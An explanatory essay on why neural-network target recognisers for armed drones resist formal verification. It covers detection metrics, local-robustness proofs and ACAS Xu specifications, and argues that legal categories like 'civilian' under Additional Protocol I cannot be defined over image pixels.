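# Verifying military target recognition without a formal definition of the target

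## What it means to verify a target recogniser

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to find and identify military objects in data from sensors such as radar, sonar, thermal imagers or ordinary cameras. Armies want it mostly for speed. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, Ratches (2011) gave a shorter engagement timeline as ATR's primary value to a weapons system. In some systems, a person checks each report before anyone acts on it, which engineers call *aided* target recognition. Other systems, such as missiles that select their targets after launch, act without this check.

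The military literature divides target recognition into levels, which *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) sets out for army targets. Detection means telling an object from the background, classification means telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, recognition means telling a tank from an armoured personnel carrier or a self-propelled gun, and identification means naming the exact model. Systems of the early 1980s used features that designers picked by hand, such as height-to-length ratio, and did little better than guessing at recognition in government tests. Today a recogniser is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled images.

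To verify a recogniser is to establish that it behaves correctly on every relevant input, including those the testers didn't anticipate. That requires a precise definition of "correctly", which is surprisingly hard to write for images. For example, suppose a drone's camera watches a road, a recogniser processes each frame, and the requirement is that it must not report a tracked excavator as a tank. The excavator has tracks, a heavy body, a cab that turns like a turret, and an arm that looks like a gun from some angles. Testers call such an object a "confuser", which the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines as a target-like object deliberately included in an experiment to see whether it confuses the system. On the army's scale, a recogniser that reports the excavator as a tank has correctly classified it as a tracked vehicle but made a mistake at the next level,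 recognition.

### Boxes, confidences and scores

For each image, the recogniser outputs a list of detections. Each detection has a class (such as "tank"), a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the supposed object, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence need not equal the probability that the detection is correct. For example, of a thousand detections with confidence 0.8, 600 might be correct, or 950. The operator picks a confidence threshold and discards every detection below it.

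Testers score detections against boxes that people have drawn by hand around the real objects. The usual measure of agreement between a reported box $B$ and a true box $G$ is intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(B,G)=\frac{|B\cap G|}{|B\cup G|}$$

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the recogniser outputs a box of the same size but shifted 20 pixels to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the overlap is 0.67. Many benchmarks accept an overlap of 0.5 or more.

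A detection is a true positive if it has the right class and overlaps a real object enough. A detection that matches no real object of its class is a false positive (military testers say "false alarm"), and a real object that no detection matches is a false negative, or miss. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects the recogniser finds.

An invented test contains four tanks and one excavator, which is alone in its frame. The recogniser outputs five "tank" boxes, listed in descending order of confidence.

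| Confidence | What the box contains | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | tank | true positive | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | tank | true positive | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.80 | excavator | false positive | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | tank | true positive | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | shadow | false positive | 3/5 | 3/4 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the first four rows count as detections, and precision and recall are both 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the excavator error but also one of the correctly detected tanks, so precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 50%.

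Where to put the threshold therefore depends on which mistake is worse. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents, picks the threshold that gives each model its best F2 score on a separate set of images, and F2 gives recall more weight than precision. That makes sense for a beach, where a false alarm does little harm, but a false alarm on an armed drone may kill someone.

Average precision avoids the choice by summarising all thresholds at once. The recipe is the same for tanks as for farm animals, and *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) goes through it in order: rank all boxes by confidence, compute precision and recall after each one, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. Most implementations first smooth out the zigzags by giving each recall level the best precision available at that level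 or any higher one. In the example this smoothed precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 beyond that, because the recogniser never finds the fourth tank:

$$\mathrm{AP}=0.5\times 1+0.25\times 0.75+0.25\times 0\approx 0.69$$

Developers publish this sort of number, but it is nearly useless for the excavator question. If the third box contained a boulder instead of an excavator, the score would still be 0.69. Twenty more false tanks, all with confidences below 0.60, wouldn't change it either, because they come after the last correct detection. But if the second tank's box is the one that is 20 pixels off, a tester who requires an overlap of 0.75 must count it as an error, and average precision falls to 0.375 although the recogniser has done nothing different. Some benchmarks, including *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), average the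 score over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which rewards neat boxes but doesn't help to establish what is inside them.

Military testers have a more direct measure, the confuser rejection rate, which is the percentage of confusers that the system does not label as targets. Testers must still decide how to count errors before they can use it. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of video in which a single rock can produce 30 false alarms a second, and raises the question of whether to count these as one false alarm or many. The same question applies to an excavator beside a road, and the answer can change the reported failure rate by a factor of hundreds.

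### A requirement as a pair of conditions

All of these scores describe behaviour on a finite pile of images. A specification covers a whole set of inputs, most of which nobody will ever look at. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, use the standard form, a pair $(\Phi,\Psi)$. The precondition $\Phi$ picks out the inputs that the guarantee covers, and $\Psi$ is the condition that the outputs must then meet. A network $N$ satisfies the specification if

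$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \Phi(x)\Rightarrow\Psi(N(x))$$

A counterexample is any single $x$ for which $\Phi(x)$ is true and $\Psi(N(x))$ is false.

For some networks both halves are easy to write. The favourite case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes and explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle $\theta$ at which it lies, its relative heading $\psi$, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each outputs five scores, one for every possible advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score wins. One thing an engineer would want from these networks is that they never answer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017),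 in *Reluplex*, wrote that precondition like this, in feet, radians and feet per second:

$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad -0.06\le\theta\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960$$

"Straight ahead" here means an angle of less than 3.5 degrees to either side, and "towards" means a heading within about 2.4 degrees of the exact opposite. The cut-offs are debatable, but they make clear which situations are included. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved that this holds on all 42 networks they checked it on.

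A specification that is easy to write can still be wrong. Katz and colleagues also checked whether "clear of conflict" ever gets the worst score of the five advisories when the intruder is distant and much slower, which their specification ruled out. They found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. This behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so the requirement was unnecessary. A specification can also be right but too narrow. For example, a property of a single advisory does not rule out a collision caused by a series of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a simulated encounter in which early-prototype networks steer the aircraft into a near mid-air collision through successive advisories over 159 seconds.

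If the input is an image instead of the five numbers, a colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels gives 921,600 values. The output half of the excavator specification is still easy to state formally. It requires that no detection in the output list has the class "tank" and a confidence of 0.5 or more, and by that condition the third row of the table is already a counterexample. The precondition should be "the image shows a tracked excavator and no tank", but nobody knows how to turn that English sentence into a formula over the pixel values that is true of exactly the images it describes. None of the 921,600 values is the distance to an excavator or the angle of its arm.

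Instead, verification researchers mostly write a precondition around one photograph $x_0$ that a person has already labelled. It covers every image in which no pixel value differs from $x_0$ by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest that shows the state of the art in verification tools. Its benchmarks include ACAS Xu and an object detector, a cut-down version of YOLO that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. For the detector, a tool has to show that under any small enough disturbance of a given image, the detector still reports the same object with sufficient confidence in at least one box. Such a guarantee is worth having, but for the drone it would cover only one excavator in one photograph and in nearly identical pictures.

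Another weakness of the excavator specification is that a recogniser that never reported anything would satisfy it. No precondition can fix this, so a second specification must require the recogniser to find real tanks, for the same reason that precision means little without recall.

### Proof, falsification and sampling

Given a specification, there are different ways to collect evidence about it, and people often use the word "verified" loosely for all of them.

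A proof covers every input that meets the precondition, without trying them one at a time. The tool computes limits on the network's output over a whole region of inputs, and splits the region or the network's internal cases where those limits are too loose to give an answer. This can take too long to finish. Katz and colleagues proved one ACAS Xu property on 41 networks but ran out of time on the other four, so it is unknown whether the property holds for those. In the 2026 competition, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, running out of time earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The winning tool produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples in the main track. A proof is also only as trustworthy as the program that produced it. The organisers marked one of the winning tool's results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one of the weaker tools had 955 such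 results.

Falsification is a search for one failure. For the drone, it might find an excavator at dusk, 900 metres away with its arm level, that the recogniser reports as a tank with confidence 0.83 (invented figures again). One such case refutes the specification and gives engineers something to fix. It does not show how common the problem is, because a good search concentrates on conditions where failure is likely and so finds failures far more often than an ordinary flight would. If the search finds nothing, the failure may be absent or the search may have been poor.

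Sampling estimates how often failures happen. If the recogniser reports 6 of 2,000 randomly drawn excavator scenes as tanks, the estimated failure rate is 0.3%. That estimate applies only to the distribution the scenes came from. If they were mostly recorded at midday in dry weather, it is of little use to a unit that flies at dusk in the rain. Even a large sample cannot prove that failures never happen. Before the work on *Reluplex*, certification methods for ACAS Xu had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues called insufficient for such a proof because the networks accept a continuous range of inputs and any finite test leaves gaps. Rare failures are also hard to measure in the field. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, testers confirming a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would need to know the true contents of an area nearly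 the size of Connecticut.

### What a simulator supplies, and who needs the result

A simulator avoids part of this problem. Its renderer produces an image from scene parameters such as object type, distance, time of day and rain. The missing precondition can then be stated as constraints on these parameters: the object is a tracked excavator, there is no tank, the distance is between 300 and 1,500 metres, and the hour is between 6 and 20. These constraints closely resemble the ACAS Xu inequalities, and a program can check them. The parameters also supply the labels. Labels on real footage are expert opinions about what it shows, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* treats truth as known absolutely only when the data are synthetic.

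However, the guarantee now applies only to rendered images. Ratches reported that in earlier tests with simulated imagery, detection rates were close to those on real imagery but false alarm rates were very different, probably because false alarms arise in the background and the simulated backgrounds were not realistic enough. That evidence is old, and rendering has improved a great deal since. But the false alarm rate is the one that matters here, because an excavator reported as a tank is a false alarm.

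The official who conducts a weapons review, a state's legal assessment of whether it can lawfully use a new weapon, is one of the people who need the result. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are parties to it to conduct these reviews. The reviewer must judge what the drone will do in the places and conditions where the armed forces expect to fly it, and an excavator working on a road is normally a civilian object with a civilian in the cab. An average precision of 0.69 does not help the reviewer make that judgement, but a counterexample at dusk and 900 metres does, because the reviewer can ask for a fix or a limit on use. A failure rate also helps if somebody can say which scenes it came from and how closely they resemble the ones the drone will encounter.

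## Why no formula over pixels defines a tank

The drone's two specifications, one against false tanks and one against missed tanks, both still lack a precondition over pixels. Faster proof tools would not help, because no proof can begin without that precondition.

### Tank images in pixel space

Suppose the camera produces grey images of one megapixel at 8 bits, so that each of a million pixels has a whole-number value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The number of possible images is

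$$256^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 10^{2{,}408{,}240}$$

Because this number is finite, a list of every image that shows a tank would trivially define one. But the list would be far too long to write down, since the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. A useful definition must be short enough for a person to read and check.

ACAS Xu allowed a short definition because "straight ahead" is a range of a single input. Images of tanks can't be described so simply. If the tank turns by 90 degrees, its outline changes from a long box to a narrow one. If the drone moves back from 300 metres to 1,500, the tank covers 1/25 as many pixels. A tree can hide the tracks, and a thermal camera can show a hot engine deck as bright where an ordinary camera shows dark paint. Any of these can change most of the pixel values that depict the vehicle while the image still shows a tank.

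Similarity between pixel values is also a poor guide to what an image shows. Suppose an excavator covers 2,000 of the image's million pixels, and replacing it with a tank changes those pixels by 60 grey levels on average (all figures are invented). The average change over the whole image is 0.12 levels. If the excavator stays and a cloud darkens the whole scene by 20 levels, the average change is 20 levels. By this measure, the original picture is about 170 times closer to the picture of a tank than to the picture of the same excavator under a cloud.

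There are also images that no formula could sort correctly. At five kilometres, a tank and an excavator might both appear as the same six grey pixels, so an image with the same million pixel values could show a tank on one day and an excavator on another. Whether such an image shows a tank depends on what was in front of the camera.

None of this proves that a short formula is impossible for the clearer images. A trained network is itself a formula, with a huge number of constants that nobody can read. Researchers mostly word the claim with some care. For example, *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) calls specifications of what a model should do with images or text "often impractical—if not impossible".

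### A definition would itself be a recogniser

Suppose a contractor delivers a program $P$ that takes any image and outputs "yes" if it shows a tank and "no" otherwise. The engineer can now write the precondition as $P(x)=\text{yes}$. But $P$ is itself a recogniser. If it is always right, the drone could use $P$ instead of the network. If nobody knows whether it is, a proof that relies on $P$ establishes only that the network agrees with $P$. Checking whether $P$ is right requires a specification for $P$, and its precondition is again "the image shows a tank".

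Most software avoids this regress. For example, the specification of a sorting program can itself be a program, which checks that each item is no smaller than the one before it and that the output contains the same items as the input. That check is much simpler than the sorting, and a person can read it and see that it is right. For images of tanks, nobody knows of a check that is simpler than recognising the tank.

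Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a car that must brake for stop signs. Writing that requirement formally would mean describing the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign in terms of pixels. Anyone who could do that could program a detector directly from the description and would not need machine learning. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, reaches the same conclusion about pictures of dogs and cats, but qualifies it with "probably". The qualification is right, because a definition can be correct and still too slow or too big to use. The lookup table for ACAS Xu was one such definition, but nobody has a table like that for tanks.

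The regress also occurs in practice. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network developed by Audi that takes a road image and outputs the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. They could not express "the road bends strongly to the right" in pixels, so they trained a second network, called a characteriser, on images labelled yes or no for the bend. The characteriser took its inputs from the late layers of the Audi network.

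With the characteriser as the precondition, they obtained a proof that assumes, among other things, that a characteriser which matched every label in its training data is also right about every other image. They admit that this may be false, and they call $\gamma$ the probability that an image has the property and the characteriser misses it. The proof leaves out those images, so the guarantee holds only with probability $1-\gamma$. Estimating $\gamma$ requires testing the characteriser on more labelled images, so the proof depends on a test. For some properties, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the characteriser did hardly better than chance, probably because the Audi network's late layers had discarded that information. The same could happen with the drone if its recogniser's late layers barely distinguish excavators from tanks. A characteriser that reads those layers couldn't distinguish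 them either, and it would fail on the images that matter.

Xie and colleagues also use a second network as the precondition. They advise training it on different data, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two networks don't share systematic errors. This makes shared mistakes rarer, but it doesn't show that the second network is right.

### What labelled photographs settle

Machine learning works without a definition because developers supply examples. Suppose the developers of the drone's recogniser have a million photographs, each with a correct label. Each label fixes the right answer at one point in pixel space. The labels don't determine the answer at the remaining points, which still number about $10^{2{,}408{,}240}$. A function could match all million labels and report a tank in every other image. Trained networks don't behave like that, and they usually do well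 on new photographs, but the labels don't guarantee this. Developers know it from testing the networks on new photographs.

The labels also depend on the labeller's decisions. Two careful people may disagree about whether a burnt-out hull, a turret showing above a wall, or an inflatable decoy counts as a tank, and the training data will contain whichever answer the labeller gave. A labeller who looks only at the image has to guess what the smudge at five kilometres is. If the labeller knows from a ground team what the vehicle was, the label is correct but records something that isn't in the image. A recogniser that matched every label would reproduce all of these decisions, including the bad ones.

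Researchers get a provable property from finitely many examples by extending each photograph's label to images that differ only slightly from it. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, call this practice "data as specification" and describe it as a very overfitted way of learning a specification, since it covers almost nothing beyond the examples.

### One photograph and its near copies

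For a photograph $x_0$ that a person has labelled "tracked excavator, no tank", the local precondition is

$$\Phi(x):\quad |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,1{,}000{,}000$$

Researchers call the set of images that meet this condition a norm ball or $\epsilon$-ball, although it is a box. With $\epsilon=2$, each pixel can take five values (fewer if it is nearly black or white), so the ball contains up to $5^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx10^{698{,}970}$ images. That is too many to test one by one, but a proof covers them all. To a person, however, they all look like the same photograph with faint grain.

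Suppose the excavator's arm has a grey value of 60 and the pale road behind it has a value of 180. By the next video frame, the drone has drifted enough to shift the picture by one pixel. Along the edges of the arm, some pixels change from 60 to 180 and others from 180 to 60. The precondition allows a change of only 2, so this change of 120 puts the frame outside the guarantee, even though it shows the same excavator from almost the same angle. A photograph taken from the front, or with the arm raised, would differ much more.

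Increasing $\epsilon$ to fix this soon produces contradictions. If a photograph has only two grey values, 60 for an excavator and 180 for the road, then the ball with $\epsilon=60$ includes a blank image in which every pixel is 120. The ball around a photograph of a tank with the same two grey values includes that blank image too. The excavator specification then forbids a tank report on the blank image and the tank specification requires one, so no recogniser can satisfy both.

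The other remedy is to use more photographs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers don't typically care about a single ball and ideally want to understand all the "relevant" ones. For the excavator there are far too many. A coarse grid of a million positions in the frame, 360 headings, 100 distances and 100 kinds of light, ignoring the arm, the background and the weather, gives $3.6\times10^{12}$ photographs, which would take one person about 114,000 years to label at one per second.

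Even in much smaller problems, balls around reference points cover little of the region where the same answer is correct. Geng and colleagues mapped head-on encounters in ACAS Xu and marked the region where the correct advisory is "weak left". Balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of that region. Each ball can grow only until it meets an input that gets a different advisory, and the balls are boxes, which fit the region's irregular shape poorly.

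Proofs for image networks also take a lot of computation, even at tiny values of $\epsilon$. Ladner and colleagues give results for classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. One network classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly, but a leading tool could prove that the correct answer survives every change of up to two levels in each colour value for only 66.0% of the test photographs. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to eight levels, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Of 60,000 such proof attempts across six networks, the tool failed to finish 2,994 within the 1,000-second limit.

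There is one more catch. The common definition of local robustness, as Alberti and colleagues write it, is

$$\forall x'.\ \|x-x'\|\le\epsilon\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(x')$$

This formula requires the answer to stay the same, but it doesn't specify which answer is correct. A recogniser that reported the excavator as a tank everywhere in the ball would satisfy it. The engineer has to add the correct answer to the output condition by hand, and that answer comes from the person who labelled the photograph.

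### The specification problem from 2016 to 2026

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry first published in July 2016 and revised in 2017, contains an influential early statement of the problem. They start from the premise that formal verification needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. Engineers who verify a device driver or a circuit can normally supply all three. For systems that learn, Seshia and colleagues list five challenges, the second of which is specification. Their example is a module in a car that distinguishes humans from other objects. They ask what its specification would be and what language anyone would write it in, and they don't claim to have the answer.

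They add that writing formal specifications for such components is hard, and "perhaps even impossible" if the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human. The comparison fits image recognition because human judgement is the standard there too. They propose specifying the whole system instead of the component. For example, the requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state formally without referring to pixels or the neural network.

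A rule for the whole system works less well for the drone than for the car. A car should avoid hitting any object, so its distance rule doesn't need object classes. But whether a drone strike is a mistake depends on what the vehicle is. A rule such as "never attack an excavator" doesn't mention pixels, but someone still has to define which objects count as excavators.

Later work makes the same point about other objects. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, ask how anyone would formally specify that a classifier recognises pedestrians correctly, and conclude that this is impossible in a form verification tools can use. They add that local robustness "tells us nothing" about which kinds of images a network generally gets right. The excavator example has the same problem, because a proof about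 one photograph doesn't cover the view from the other side. In his slides *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Seshia asks "How do you specify 'a car'?" and raises the question of large changes in pixel space that leave the input equivalent. Driving round the excavator also changes the pixels greatly while the object stays the same.

Recent verification work on images still relies mostly on local preconditions. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) states that most existing work takes local robustness as its specification, and Alberti and colleagues also describe the field as centred on robustness. Ladner and colleagues report on a 2026 competition in which nearly all the benchmarks with ordinary photographs use small changes to the pixels of given images. One of them, for a small vision transformer (a newer type of image network),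 allows each pixel value to change by only one level.

A few of the competition's benchmarks have preconditions that describe sets of images other than balls. MetaRoom covers the images a camera would record as it moves slightly in a room. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation to either side. Covering a one-degree turn would take 2,000 such ranges. Another benchmark uses a second network to produce sheared versions of handwritten digits. A third attaches an image generator to the network under test, so that the precondition constrains five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle. Such preconditions can describe more interesting sets of images than a ball can, but the guarantee then covers only the images the generator produces.

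The language for writing specifications has been another limitation. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that VNN-LIB, the standard language, can't express everything users want to specify. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version that allows nonlinear formulas and properties of several networks at once. This helps with some problems, but not with the tank, because nobody knows what formula would define one in the new version either.

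In their October 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues take much the same position as the white paper did ten years earlier. They note that safety requirements concern objects and the relations between them rather than pixels, and they accept that nobody can completely specify how such systems behave at the level of the model. They too want to move the guarantee to the system as a whole.

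### People have no definition either

Armies let tank gunners shoot even though gunners can't state which patterns of light on the retina count as a tank. Software shouldn't have to provide a formula for this when gunners don't.

This objection is right that a recogniser can be good enough to use without a formal definition of its target. Armies accept gunners on their performance in training and exercises, without any proof that they will identify targets correctly. If a gunner fires at an excavator, a superior can question him and a court can try him. An army could accept a recogniser on its performance too, without needing the formula, but it could not then claim that the recogniser had been proved correct.

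Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned the comparison with people into a requirement that a program can check. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the software's decision either. They showed car images to about 2,000 participants and altered the images in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes of brightness. They scored each change from 0, for no visible loss of quality, towards 1 as the picture degraded. People coped with frost up to 0.84, so the software's accuracy must not drop anywhere in that range, which is far wider than a ball of two grey levels. Testing 13 image classifiers against such requirements revealed weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

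Still, their formal definition of accuracy uses a function $f^*$ that returns the true label of every image. That function is itself the missing definition, and in practice they can evaluate it only on images that already have labels. The eight changes, which include frost and blur, also don't move the camera, so none of them shows the other side of the car.

Two hundred correct answers also justify less confidence about the next picture when they come from a network than when they come from a gunner. Someone who recognises an excavator in one picture will still recognise it with faint grain added, so an examiner doesn't need to check. A network does need that check because slight changes to an input can produce an entirely different output, as Xie and colleagues note. Hu and colleagues show altered pictures of cars that people easily recognise but ResNet50, a widely used classifier, gets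 wrong.

A recogniser also can't take over the gunner's responsibility, because nobody can put it on trial. That responsibility has to lie with the people who built it, approved it or launched the drone. Unlike the gunner, they make their decisions before the excavator comes into view, so they need to know in advance which kinds of scene the recogniser fails on.

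## Why "civilian" is not a visual class

Even if a recogniser correctly named the object in every clear image, and so never labelled an excavator as a tank, the drone's operator still would not know what the law allows them to attack. Armies also use excavators, to dig trenches and anti-tank ditches, and the recogniser would label both an army's machine and a farmer's as "tracked excavator".

### The definitions in Additional Protocol I

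Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also contains the duty to review new weapons, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. The United States is not a party, but this principle of distinction is also customary law, so it binds states outside the treaty.

Article 50 refers to lists of people who count as members of a side's forces, and defines everyone else as a civilian. The lists include soldiers, members of organised resistance movements that belong to that side, and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. The definition mentions no clothing, age or behaviour that would appear in a photograph. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes these treaties and publishes guidance on them. For civil wars, its *Civilian person* defines a civilian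 as anyone who belongs neither to the state's armed forces nor to an organised armed group. Members of such groups often wear ordinary clothes.

Article 52 treats objects in a similar way, so that a civilian object is any object that is not a military objective. A military objective has to pass two tests. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. With $o$ for the object and $t$ for the time, the definition is

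$$\text{Objective}(o,t)\iff \text{Contributes}(o,t)\wedge\text{Advantage}(o,t)$$

Neither condition on the right of this formula refers to an image. For example, a burnt-out tank still looks like a tank, but destroying it again may bring no advantage.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol explains the four ways an object can contribute to military action. A tank or a fortification contributes by its nature. A bridge may contribute by its location, if an army needs to cross it. "Use" means an object's current function, and "purpose" means its intended future use. A civilian object such as a school can therefore become a military objective if an army houses troops in it.

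Civilian status doesn't settle whether someone may be a target, either. Under Article 51, civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that people who take part remain civilians and lose their protection only for that period. The treaties don't define direct participation, as the ICRC (2006) pointed out in a background document. The criteria in later ICRC guidance, which does not bind states, are whether an act is likely to do enough harm, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether it is designed to support one side against the other.

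Some people who are not civilians are also protected from attack. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people whose wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves. They keep the protection only while they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. A program that sorted people perfectly into "civilian" and "soldier" would still list some protected soldiers as targets, and would list civilians who may lawfully be attacked as protected.

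Article 50 of the treaty also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about the person's status. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools, houses and places of worship. Neither article quantifies doubt, and the recogniser's confidence can't be used to measure it, because a confidence of 0.95 in "excavator" concerns only the type of machine, not who is using it.

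### Identical images with different legal answers

Suppose the drone films an excavator cutting a ditch beside the road. In one case, a farmer is digging it for irrigation. In the other, a contractor is digging it to stop tanks. The machine, the ditch, the light and the camera position are the same, so every pixel is the same. The farmer's excavator is a civilian object. The contractor's excavator contributes to military action by its use, and it is a military objective if destroying it offers a definite advantage. (The contractor in the cab may well be a civilian, whose own protection is a separate question.)

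Let $s$ be everything visible in the scene, $r(s)$ the image it produces, and $h$ the facts that leave no trace in the image, such as who ordered the ditch. The legal answer $L(s,h)$ depends on both. If two cases have the same $s$ but

$$L(s,h_1)\ne L(s,h_2),$$

then any program that receives only $r(s)$ must give both the same answer, and it gets one of them wrong. If a share $p$ of the cases with that image are military objectives, the program's error rate on them is at least $\min(p,1-p)$.

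Suppose that in 100 such cases, farmers own 90 of the excavators and the other 10 are digging for the army. The most accurate rule is "always civilian", which is wrong ten times. A larger network trained on another million photographs couldn't improve on that. A longer lens would have shown whether the six grey pixels at five kilometres were a tank, but here it would only give a sharper picture of the same excavator.

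The presumption in case of doubt also leads to "civilian" in this sample, which means missing ten military objectives. If 90 of the excavators are digging for the army, what the presumption requires is harder to say. The treaty does not specify a percentage at which doubt ends, and an attacker who treated "probably military" as good enough would hit ten farmers.

The same problem arises with people, and it troubled lawyers long before anyone proposed automating the decision. The ICRC guidance mentions the old question of whether someone can be "a protected farmer by day and a targetable fighter at night". A photograph of that man working in his field may look just like one of a neighbour who has never fought.

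### What an image can show

Images do help with some of the legal conditions. The table assumes a clear picture from a good camera and takes each condition separately.

| Legal condition | What the image might show | Can the image settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the armed forces (Article 50) | Uniform, insignia, weapon | Often in a uniformed army, rarely for fighters in ordinary clothes |
| Direct part in hostilities (Article 51) | Someone firing, or carrying, digging or driving | Sometimes for firing, rarely for the rest |
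| Surrender (Article 41) | Raised hands, a white flag | Sometimes, if the person is close enough to the camera |
| Incapacity through wounds (Article 41) | A person lying still, blood, bandages | Sometimes, but the person may be hiding or resting |
| Military by nature (Article 52) | A tank, a howitzer | Often |
| Military by location (Article 52) | A bridge, a hill | Rarely, because it depends on where armies need to move |
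| Military by use (Article 52) | A school with trucks outside | Rarely, because troops may be indoors and trucks may deliver food |
| Military by purpose (Article 52) | A half-built hall | Hardly ever, because it depends on somebody's plans |
| Definite military advantage (Article 52) | The object's position and condition | Hardly ever, because it depends on the attacker's operation |

Surrender is easier to see than most things that involve intention. Under Article 41, a person surrenders by *clearly expressing* an intention to do so, and people do that with visible signs. A man walking towards a checkpoint may intend to attack it or to go to work, and he may look the same either way until he acts. Video can help by showing whether someone who raised their hands then reaches for a weapon, but hours of video of a closed school building might not reveal who sleeps in it.

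The drone's task falls in one of the better rows because tanks are military by nature. Telling them from excavators therefore answers a legally relevant question, and a camera can often help. The recogniser's report is one piece of evidence about an object's status. It can support the claim that the object is of a military kind, but a report that the object is not a tank doesn't show that it is civilian.

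### Sharkey's argument about code

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, used the missing definition of a civilian to argue for a ban on robots that select and attack targets by themselves. Sharkey wrote that robots lack three things they would need to respect the principle of distinction: sensors and vision good enough to separate combatants from civilians, a definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code, and common sense about what is happening on a battlefield.

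A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write in a programming language, provided they specify every element in enough detail. Nobody has such a procedure for distinguishing civilians from combatants, and the law doesn't provide the missing detail. According to Sharkey, the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.

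Sharkey gives the Israeli Harpy as an example of a weapon that distinguishes in a weak sense. It circles until it detects a radar signal, checks a database to see whether the radar is friendly, and dives onto it if not. It reacts the same way to a radar at an air-defence site and one on top of a school. An enemy's air-defence radar could be a military objective in either place, but on the school the attacker would also have to weigh the expected harm to the pupils against the military advantage, and the radar signal carries no information about pupils.

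Sharkey's point about definitions proves less on its own than he wants. Tanks have no definition in terms of pixels either, yet networks trained on labelled examples find them. A program could also apply a negative definition easily if the attacker had the enemy's complete personnel list and knew everyone's identity, since it would only have to check who is not on the list. But attackers don't have those facts and can't get them from a picture. With that addition the argument is strong, and it applies to trained networks as much as to hand-written programs. Even if a developer labels a million photographs "civilian" or "combatant", a network can't learn to tell the two apart from the photographs where the label depends on something outside them.

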